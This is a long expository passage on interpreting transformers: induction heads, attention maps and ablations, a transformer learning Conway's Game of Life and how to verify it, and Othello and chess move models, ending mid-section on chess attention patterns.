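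The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position before and adds that token's identity to what the position already contains:

| Position | Token | What the first head adds | Does the addition match "Aunt"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | nothing | no |
| 2 | Sally | "the token before was Aunt" | yes |
| 3 | smiled | "the token before was Sally" | no |
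| 4 | Aunt | "the token before was smiled" | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, it computes its query from the current token, "Aunt". It computes its keys from the information that the first head added, so the query matches the key at position 2. If that position scores 6 and the others score 0, softmax gives it an attention weight of about 0.99. The value vector at position 2 carries that position's own token, "Sally", so the head's output makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

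If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing, which makes the first position an attention sink.

Elhage and colleagues note that an induction head's attention map is both informative and misleading. It correctly shows that the head copies from "Sally", but it shows no link between the two occurrences of "Aunt", although that match determines where the head attends. Someone who saw only this map would miss the role of the previous-token head.

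### Random tokens and weights

In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Sally" simply because names often follow "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues therefore fed the model a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times, so that only the repetition could help predict the next token. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Like a shifted test, this separates the induction rule from learned associations between words.

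The account can also be checked against the model's weights. Multiplying the right matrices from both heads gives a table of how strongly each current token matches each possible previous token. If the account is correct, tokens should mostly match themselves. A second table, for the value vectors, should show that attending to a token makes that token more likely as output. Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues, which are mostly positive when tokens on the whole strengthen themselves and evenly split between positive and negative when the table is random. In the model they studied, every induction head was strongly positive on both tables. They acknowledge that this does not prove copying, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely.

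Wen and colleagues' warning about single weight matrices doesn't apply directly here, because these tables combine matrices from several parts of the network. But Elhage and colleagues later found a software error that had hidden some connections between heads, so the account was a little too simple. The connection to the previous-token head remained, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

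Weights can also distinguish mechanisms that produce the same attention pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second way to follow the induction rule in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this version, an earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 2. Its attention map looks the same as in the first mechanism, and it also passes the test with random tokens.

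### Training, architecture and ablation

Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later ones without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning as the model's average loss on the 50th token of a text minus its average loss on the 500th, where a lower loss means a better prediction.

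They followed 34 transformers through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. Its in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

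The models also began to make the mistakes that the induction rule would produce. The opening of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter". During the abrupt change, a model got worse at predicting "Potter" in that first mention, because it now gave more probability to a repeat of "Dursley".

This evidence is correlational. The models might first learn to combine heads at that point, which could enable other mechanisms as well as induction heads. For large models, Olsson and colleagues also had only 15 snapshots from all of training, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence. Later theoretical work by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified setting, movement in only three dimensions of the parameter space accounted for the heads' emergence, and that the time this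 took grew with the square of the input length.

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$k_j'=g\,k_j+(1-g)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Sally" now contains information about "Aunt", so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply it. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now improve as well, and deeper models should improve sooner, and both happened. The experiment shows that this small change is enough to bring about the improvement, but large models may also have other mechanisms.

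The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without feed-forward networks, disabling induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. It also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward networks, although there it is harder to tell how much the heads contribute, because attention and feed-forward layers interact. These models had at most six layers. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models, which had up to about 13 billion parameters. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

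| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and known mechanism |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

### Several jobs in one head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, so a head that fits the definition may also do other things. In a 40-layer model, they found a head that passed this test and also helped to translate. In a text with the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier word whose translation came next. Another head handled lines such as "July bird: 0", in which the number stood for a combination like month and animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier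 lines with the same combination.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that these behaviors may all follow a looser form of one rule: find something similar to the current context, then predict something similar to what followed. Exact copying would then be a special case. The translation head's behavior on random sequences is consistent with this reading, since it scored high for attending to the right place (0.85) but low for copying the token it found there (0.20). However, these examples cover only a few selected heads and texts, and Olsson and colleagues call them anecdotal.

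Sceptics reply that an account based on repeated sequences describes only part of a head's behaviour. One of the researchers who first described induction heads has answered that having a badly described job is different from having several jobs. For example, a neuron labelled "golden retriever" may turn out to respond to floppy ears on any dog, but it would still have a single job. The same researcher thinks induction is the main job of most induction heads, but bases this on informal inspection of many random texts. Heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on one dataset, according to the description of HeadVis, a tool for testing ideas about what heads do, in Anthropic's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

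### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating a head can have little effect if another head already does the same job, or if a later head takes over once the first is gone. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found that many attention layers could individually be reduced to a single head without any loss in test performance. But when the researchers pruned heads throughout the network, performance collapsed unless they kept most of the heads. The effects of removing heads separately therefore don't add up to the effect of removing them together.

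More direct evidence of compensation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to change what roughly 3 to 10% of all heads attended to in order to stop the model from repeating a name. When they held the attention weights of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions for the same effect. They attribute the difference to later heads starting to attend to the name when an earlier one stops. They mention this only in a note and leave a closer study for future work.

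Disabling a whole group of heads leaves fewer others that can take over their function. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all induction heads in models that had to learn the patterns in artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect, so general damage to the network does not explain the result. This is causal evidence from much larger models than Olsson and colleagues ablated, but the task was well suited to induction.

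### Learning from examples in larger models

People often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than falling loss. They give a model a few worked examples, such as ten words with their opposites, and then ask for the opposite of an eleventh. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which heads few-shot learning depends on in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

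Researchers have compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

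Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, and in seven models none were. But the two properties were correlated, with function vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so disabling induction heads could also remove heads that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. With this control, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still hurt it considerably, and the gap widened with model size.

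Part of the explanation may be that the spared heads performed induction in place of the ablated ones, since many of them had fairly high induction scores. But they did not compensate completely. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the same ablation of induction heads affected the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used more than the ablation of function vector heads did.

The two results can be reconciled. In Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tests, the correct answer did not appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies could not have supplied it. But copying works well for the many names and phrases that are repeated in ordinary text. Their experiments are strong evidence against the idea that induction heads do most few-shot learning in larger models, but not against the two-head mechanism itself.

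Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads may still help during training, by making it easier for models to learn the more complex function vector mechanism. In seven models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, while heads that ended up as induction heads never had high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the idea by removing induction heads during training.

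### Competition for attention

Another dispute concerns even simpler models. Elhage and colleagues described transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks as collections of "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram connects an earlier token and the current token to a possible next token, as in "keep … in mind". Researchers can read these patterns off the weights and use them to predict some odd mistakes. The earlier and current tokens together determine how much an attention head attends to the earlier one, but the earlier token alone determines what the head copies. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also favour "keep … in bay".

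In a forum discussion, a critic objected that a list of skip-trigrams leaves out the fact that attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less to another. Suppose that a model sees only the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and has to predict the last letter. Skip-trigrams add a separate contribution for each earlier letter. Between them, the two strings that end in T contain A, B, C and D once each before the Q, and so do the two that end in F. The total support for T over F is therefore the same for both pairs, so no set of skip-trigrams can get all four right.

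Two attention heads in one layer can produce the correct answer. If B is present, the first head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to C or D, favouring T for C and F for D. If A is present, the second head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to C or D, favouring F for C and T for D. For BCQ, the first head attends to B and adds nothing, while the second attends to C and correctly favours F.

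One of the paper's authors accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams, like proteins blocking one another's binding sites. On this view, the paper had never claimed that skip-trigrams act independently. The critic is right that a plain list of skip-trigrams is not mathematically equivalent to the model, but the list still shows what a head would contribute if it attended to a given token.

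They also disagreed about how far an explanation should depend on the data. The critic argued that one cannot work out a model's behaviour from its weights without knowing which tokens occur together. The author worried more about explanations that hold only for narrow data, and recalled an early study of how language models do arithmetic. The study found promising partial explanations using arithmetic expressions alone, but these failed on the full range of training text, where the same components often did mainly other things.

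### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues have developed a method for explaining attention scores in large models. They first train a separate network that rewrites the content of each position as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that researchers can label by the texts in which it is active, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". An attention score multiplies the content of two positions, so it splits into one term for each pair of features. If the querying position contains features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the other position contains features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score is

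$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\;u_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_j$$

plus terms for constant biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which combinations of features raised the score.

Kamath and colleagues tried this on a prompt that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". As in the two-head account, earlier heads had moved information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Later heads then attended to that position, partly because it held a name and partly because the name was that of an aunt or uncle. The match was therefore more abstract than a comparison of identical tokens. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead.

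The results of this method can also contradict what researchers expect. Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers found no clear sign of the steps one might expect, in which the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question.

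In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split attention scores differently. They look for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align, so that people can interpret each set separately.

Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on the competition between positions, as in the dispute about skip-trigrams. A position may get a large weight because something lowered the scores of other positions. The method calculates those scores, but researchers still have to find the important negative terms by hand. The "Aunt Sally" analysis also ignored word order, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts. Each analysis covers a single prompt, and its labels for the heads apply only to that prompt. The features don't capture everything, either. When the model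 answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the method traced its attention to features that marked the correct option, but the uncaptured remainder hid much of how the model had computed those features.

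## The Game of Life: an attention map that looks like the rule

The rule of Conway's Game of Life is known in advance, whereas researchers who studied induction heads had to work out which rule the heads followed before they could test it. A May 2025 blog post, *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life just from examples*, described a small transformer with perfect test results and an attention map that looked just like the rule. Readers still disagreed about whether the transformer had learned the rule.

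### The rule

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, runs on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, and all cells update at the same time. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its current state, and any other cell is dead.

The rule is local. A cell's next state depends only on the 3-by-3 block around it, and there are only 2⁹ = 512 such blocks. The rule is also exact. Jacob Springer, who has trained networks on Life, said in TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020) that a network that fails even once has not correctly learned the rules. It is harder to say how many successes are enough to show that a network has learned them.

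A very small network can follow the rule. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote one by hand with 25 parameters. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same few weights to every 3-by-3 block. For a cell with state $c$ (1 for alive, 0 for dead) and $n$ live neighbours, it computes

$$a=\max(0,\;n+0.1c-3),\qquad b=\max(0,\;n+c-2)$$

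and then $b-10a$, with negative results set to zero. The cases where the rule changes its answer come out as follows:

| Cell now | Live neighbours | $a$ | $b$ | $b-10a$ | Cell next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | alive |
| dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | −8 | dead |
| alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | dead |

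The network has to do two things: count the live cells in the block, and decide what the count means.

### The transformer and its map

A convolutional network uses only the block around each cell, whereas a transformer lets each cell on a 16-by-16 board attend to all 256 cells. The transformer therefore has to learn which cells are neighbours. The network in the post learned a vector for each position on the board and trained on randomly generated boards whose edges wrapped around.

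In replies to critics, the post's author said that the trained attention weights approximated an average over each cell's 3-by-3 block. Such an average is almost enough to apply the rule. With equal weights of 1/9, it is $(n+c)/9$, where $n$ is the number of live neighbours and $c$ is 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. An average of 3/9 means either a dead cell with three live neighbours or a live cell with two, and both will be alive in the next step. An average of 4/9 is ambiguous, because a live cell with three live neighbours survives while a dead cell with four stays dead. The network therefore also needs the cell's own state, which the residual connection can supply.

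Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal vectors, could recover both the number of live neighbours and the cell's previous state after the attention step. A classifier layer then produced the next state. Training counted as finished once the network had predicted 1,024 training batches perfectly and run 100 games for 100 steps without an error.

### What the critics disputed

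Citing the map, the probes and the accuracy together, the author asked, "How could it not be computing the game of life algorithm?" The network can't have memorised boards, since it had never seen the test boards. The map and the probes show how it could get the answers, and its answers were all correct.

The most persistent critic replied that the attention map doesn't represent all the learned parameters. If the map were proof, nobody would have needed to run 100 games to decide whether training had finished.

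The critic is right about the map, because a 3-by-3 average would work equally well for any rule in which the next state depends on the cell's own state and its number of live neighbours. Such a rule assigns "alive" or "dead" to each of the 18 combinations of state and count, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. One of them matches the Game of Life except that a dead cell also comes alive with six live neighbours. A network that learned this rule could have the same attention map, because the difference would be in the classifier layer.

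The probes show that the count is available, but not what the classifier does with it, so they don't close this gap. The test games close most of it, because a network following the six-neighbour rule would soon make a mistake on any reasonably crowded board. The paper's combined argument is therefore much better than the argument from the map, but it depends on which boards the test included.

Other readers objected that the network works on only one size of board. The largest it had learned was 16 by 16, and running it on a larger one is not straightforward because it uses a separate learned vector for each position. One commenter expected it to do better than chance on smaller boards but to get the edges wrong, because it had learned where a 16-by-16 board wraps around. Another concluded that it had not learned the rules, since someone who knows them can apply them in a slightly different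 setting.

This disagreement is partly about words. A network could be right on every 16-by-16 board and still be unusable at 17 by 17. Conway's rule is the same everywhere on a board of any size, but this network had to learn separately which cells adjoin each of 256 positions, so at best it learned Life on a 16-by-16 board. The commenter who expected trouble at the edges suggested a position encoding that could in principle extend to larger boards, though language models with such encodings also have problems with long inputs.

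### Rare cases on random boards

After the criticism, the author ran 10,000 random boards for 100 steps each, a million steps in total, and found no errors. This is an improvement because a larger test can detect rarer errors. If 3% of random games contained an error, a test of 100 games would have about a 5% chance of finding none. A test of 10,000 games would have the same chance of finding none if 0.03% of games contained an error.

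But these limits apply only to boards drawn the same way as the test boards. Suppose a network is right about every block except the one with nine live cells. The centre cell has eight live neighbours and should die, but the network keeps it alive. If each cell is alive with probability $d$, independently of the others, a block is full with probability $d^9$. On boards half full this is 1/512, so 100 starting boards of 256 cells contain about 50 full blocks and the error shows up at once. On boards one-tenth full it is one in a billion. Even 10,000 starting boards contain only 2.56 million blocks, and the chance that any is full is about 1 in 400.

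Running each game for 100 steps helps less than one might expect, because the first board determines all the later ones, so they are not new random samples. Crowded areas also thin out quickly. A half-full board is on average only 27% full after one step.

A better remedy is to vary how full the boards are. For most of their training data, Springer and Kenyon drew a new density for each board, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of a particular block with $k$ live cells is then

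$$\int_0^1 d^{\,k}(1-d)^{9-k}\,\mathrm{d}d=\frac{1}{10\binom{9}{k}}$$

The full block has a probability of 1/10. The least likely blocks, those with four or five live cells, each have a probability of 1/1,260. A thousand such boards of 256 cells would therefore contain each of the 512 blocks at least about 200 times on average.

### Checking every block

The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed avoiding the sampling problem by checking all 512 blocks. This works because a trained network always gives the same output for the same input.

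For Springer and Kenyon's convolutional network, this check would be a complete proof, because nothing outside the block can affect the answer. The post also describes training a version of the transformer with attention weights fixed by hand to the 3-by-3 average, and reports that it passed the check on every block. If the position vectors can affect the classifier, a full check has to repeat the 512 blocks at all 256 positions, which is still only 131,072 cases.

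The proof doesn't apply to the network that learned its own attention, as the author acknowledged. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so each of the 247 cells outside the block has some influence. The weights also depend on the states of the cells, so changing a distant cell can change how much attention the nearby ones get. The network could in principle get a block right on one board and wrong on another. Checking every board would mean running the network on 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10⁷⁷.

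But non-zero weights outside the block don't necessarily cause errors. Suppose the cells outside the block get a total weight of $w$ and the nine cells inside share the rest equally. One more live cell in the block raises the average by $(1-w)/9$, while the outside cells together can raise it by at most $w$. Different counts therefore stay distinguishable as long as $w < (1-w)/9$, or $w < 0.1$. At $w = 0.01$, an extra live cell in the block adds 0.11 and all the outside cells together add at most 0.01. At $w = 0.2$, the outside cells could make the block appear to have two extra live cells.

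Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, proved a related result for rules on a single row of cells. With live cells coded as +1 and dead ones as −1, a head that gives one neighbour a weight of 0.6 produces an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when that neighbour is alive and all other cells are dead. Any weight above one half gives the average the same sign as the neighbour, whatever the states of the other cells. Gray showed that a single transformer layer with two such heads and a feed-forward network can follow any rule on three adjacent cells exactly. The attention weights in this construction depend only on position, which training does not guarantee.

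It might be possible to prove the learned network correct without running 10⁷⁷ boards. In a network with a single attention layer, the score between two cells depends only on their positions and their own states, so each pair has four possible scores. From these, one could calculate the most that the outside cells can influence each block, then check that the classifier gives the right answer throughout that range. This would be much harder with several attention layers, because later scores depend on vectors that already mix many cells. Without such a proof, the test games are strong evidence that the network is nearly always right on boards like those tested, and the map and probes are a good explanation of how it works, but they do not establish that it is right on every board.

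### How full the training boards should be

The density of the boards also affects whether a network learns the rule. Springer and Kenyon trained their smallest convolutional network from 64 random starts on boards of widely varying density. Only three runs learned Life, although the hand-written weights prove that the network can represent it. When the network was three times as wide, more than half of the runs succeeded.

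They then trained on boards of one fixed density. With 35% of cells alive, 14% of the smallest networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. If they used 128 runs per density, as they did for a wider network, that is about 18 successes at 35%, 9 at 40% and 6 at 30%, so the exact density that works best is uncertain.

Their explanation is that the best density is the one that leaves the most cells alive after one step, because the training data then contain many examples of the cases that matter, two or three live neighbours. They put this density at about 38%. One can also derive it from the rule. A cell will be alive if it has three live neighbours, or if it is alive and has two, so on a large random board the expected share of live cells after one step is

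$$56\,d^3(1-d)^5+28\,d^3(1-d)^6$$

This is highest at a density of about 36%, but it is almost flat between 35% and 38%. The table compares it with the probability of a full block:

| Cells alive at the start | Cells alive after one step | Probability that a block is full |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 38% | 36.9% | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 50% | 27.3% | 1 in 512 |
| 95% | 0.0015% | 63% |

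On very sparse or very crowded boards, a network that always answers "dead" is almost always right, and training tends to push small networks towards that answer. The table also shows that the best density for learning differs from the best density for testing. Full blocks are about 12 times rarer at 38% density than on half-full boards.

Training boards can also be designed instead of drawn at random. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, filled a single 64-by-64 board with patterns chosen to illustrate the rule and made it symmetrical, so that each block appeared in mirrored versions. They compared training on this board with training on a new random board, with a density of 38%, at every step. In one version of the smallest network, eight of ten training algorithms succeeded more often with the designed board. The success rate rose from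 60% to 95% for gradient descent with momentum but fell from 92% to 69% for another algorithm.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from the type of network. Springer and Kenyon's networks used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced ReLU with a quadratic function whose coefficients the network learns, and the smallest network then succeeded in all 128 runs on half-full boards. They argue that a quadratic suits Life better because a cell's next state changes from dead to alive and back to dead as its number of live neighbours rises. The quadratic networks also succeeded at most other densities, which suggests that the narrow peak around 35% comes more from small ReLU networks than from Life itself. Ahmed and Davis had too few successful ReLU runs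 to confirm or refute the peak.

But at 95%, every type of network they tried failed. With eight 32 by 32 boards per training step, the correct answers should contain about one live cell every eight steps, so the data give almost no examples of when a cell should be alive.

### A rule with one entry withheld

Random Life boards that are neither very sparse nor very crowded eventually contain all 512 blocks, so a network could store the right answer for each block separately. This lookup table would give the same answers as the rule on every board, and no test of the trained network's answers could tell whether it had learned the table or the rule. Gray's experiment instead withheld part of the rule during training.

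Gray used a row of cells in which a cell's next state is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule, known as Rule 150, has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray chose one pattern and never graded the network's prediction wherever that pattern occurred. The network did have to predict four steps in a row, with its own predictions as the input for the next step, so a wrong answer for the withheld pattern caused errors later. Suppose the pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1, and the network answers 0:

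| | Correct row | Row with the wrong answer for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After one step | 0 1 0 **1** 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 **0** 0 1 0 |
| After two steps | 1 1 **0 1 0** 1 1 | 1 1 **1 0 1** 1 1 |

The mistake at the first step goes ungraded, but it leads to three graded mistakes at the second.

With this rule, guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer. The patterns closest to 111 are 011, 101 and 110, and all three lead to 0, while 111 leads to 1. Every other pattern also differs in output from its closest neighbours, because changing any one cell changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods must get the withheld entry wrong.

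A two-layer transformer often got the withheld entry right. In short training runs, only 8 of 80 networks reached at least 70% accuracy on that entry, all of them on two of the eight patterns. Gray then trained networks on the other six patterns for more than four times as long, and 47 of 60 succeeded. Networks succeeded in every run for four of these patterns, but in only four of ten runs for 111.

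To check the computation in two networks that reached 100%, Gray fitted a polynomial to their outputs. For cells $L$, $C$ and $R$ with values 0 or 1, the rule is

$$L+C+R-2(LC+LR+CR)+4LCR$$

The fitted polynomials had large coefficients on the products, in roughly these proportions. This confirms that the networks computed the right function, but the perfect fit adds little beyond the networks' answers, because a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any function of eight patterns. Gray also tested the networks' internals. Disabling the first layer cut accuracy on the withheld entry to between 13% and 21%, and disabling the second cut it to zero. Probes could partly recover the neighbours' states after the first layer, but could recover the answer only after the second. Gray claims that the networks compute the rule, but does not claim that theirs is the only circuit that could do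 so.

This design rules out the possibility that the network stored an answer it had been shown, but it doesn't show that the network inferred the eighth entry from the other seven. The later mistakes revealed which answer was wrong, so the network could have used them to learn the missing entry as a separate fact. One of Gray's controls is consistent with this explanation. On a rule with 32 patterns, eight of them withheld, all ten networks succeeded when they had to predict several steps. When they had to predict only one step, none succeeded, and their average accuracy of 63.1% was about what one gets by always giving the most common withheld answer.

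Another of Gray's experiments comes closer to testing generalisation, and shows how an attention map can understate a network's use of its inputs. A transformer received five numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $u$, where applying one operation to $a$ and $b$ and a second operation to the result and $c$ gave $d$. It had to name both operations and write out the intermediate result. Gray withheld one of the 49 pairs of operations, though each operation still appeared in other pairs. Averaged over all choices of the withheld pair, the network was right 41.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method. In the four cases Gray analysed closely, the network put between 57% and 91% of its attention on $c$ while writing the intermediate result. It still depended on $a$ and $b$, because replacing either with a random number changed the first operation it named in 62 to 74% of cases.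 The map understated this dependence because earlier layers had already mixed the five inputs. Gray therefore treated the map as a description and relied on the replacements for causal evidence.

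## Othello, chess and taxi routes: what models of move sequences learn

The Game of Life transformer received the whole board as input. A model that sees only a list of moves has to work out the position or manage without it. Researchers have trained transformers on such lists from board games and street maps. Because they know the rules and can calculate the true position after every move, they can check separately whether the model's next move is legal and whether the model keeps track of the position.

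### Reading and editing the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and all trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so remembering who played where is not enough to know the current colour of each disc.

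In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT, with eight layers of eight heads, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move is a single token that names a square, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5 or that there is a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 tournament games. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate on random games, because it was still only 0.02% after the researchers retrained the model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

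Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's internal vectors. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, with accuracy above 99% in the later layers. The model predicts moves for both players, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To identify a disc's colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

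The model might not use the board that the probe decodes, so Li and colleagues edited it. They changed the internal vectors until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. In 1,000 cases where the edited position could occur in a game, the model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could lead to the edited position, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on the internal board. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the vectors.

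In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited the model's internal representation of the board one layer at a time. The edits changed the predicted moves as intended mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect, although the probes were 99.5% accurate there. In a model with only one layer, probes could read most of the board, but editing it did not change the predicted moves as expected. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, report that the board states their probes extracted played no causal role in most of 24 chess models. Their probes read the last layer, so this may be the same effect that Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found in the last two layers.

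The model may also use other methods late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often as the game went on. When few squares are empty, a simpler test may be enough to identify the legal ones. Editing the model's internal board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use both methods. The model also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% at move 58.

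### Attention to every second move

Many of Othello-GPT's heads attend mainly to one player's moves, so their attention maps look striped, with every second move dark. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads by their maps and found that more than 99% of those in the third and fourth layers attended either to the moves of the player about to move or to the opponent's, compared with only about a quarter in the last layer.

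These stripes fit the way the model represents the board. It labels each disc "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it is, so the label of an unflipped disc swaps with every move. Heads that attend two, four or six moves back could therefore copy each square's label unchanged, while heads that attend one, three or five moves back could copy it with "mine" and "yours" swapped. A student project on the model tested a version of this idea, in which the heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, with most weight on recent moves and on those that flipped the square. This account, which the student described as a rough approximation, matched the board information in the real attention output for about 82% of occupied squares.

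The same project found that the maps hardly vary between games, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games, or a typical deviation of about 0.026 per weight. That is small compared with a weight of 0.5 but close to the average weight halfway through a game, which is about 0.03, so the maps may vary more than the low variance suggests. Still, the stripes appear in game after game, even though the board positions are completely different. Most of what distinguishes one game from another must therefore be in the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and someone who saw only the maps could not tell where any disc was.

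The stripes show attention to every second move, which isn't always the same as attention to one player's moves. When a player has no legal move and has to pass, the list of moves doesn't record the pass, so the other player has two moves in a row in the list. Attention maps of such games would show whether these heads follow the player or the position in the list.

### Checkerboards in a chess model

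The same ambiguity affects a study of attention in chess. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, examined an existing model with 12 layers of 12 heads that had learned from human games and predicted legal moves 97.7% of the time. Each chess move takes two tokens, the starting square and the destination, so "e2e4" becomes "e2" and "e4". They ran 1,000 games through the model, kept the first 20 tokens of each (ten moves), and averaged each head's maps over all the games. Four regular patterns were the most common:

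| Pattern | What the head attends to | Heads (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Earlier starting squares or earlier destinations, alternating with each token | 3 |
| Big checkers | All earlier moves of one player, alternating with each move | 20 |
| Columns | Always starting squares, or always destinations | 7 |
| Window pane | One kind of token at one stage of the turn, everything about equally at other stages | 7 |

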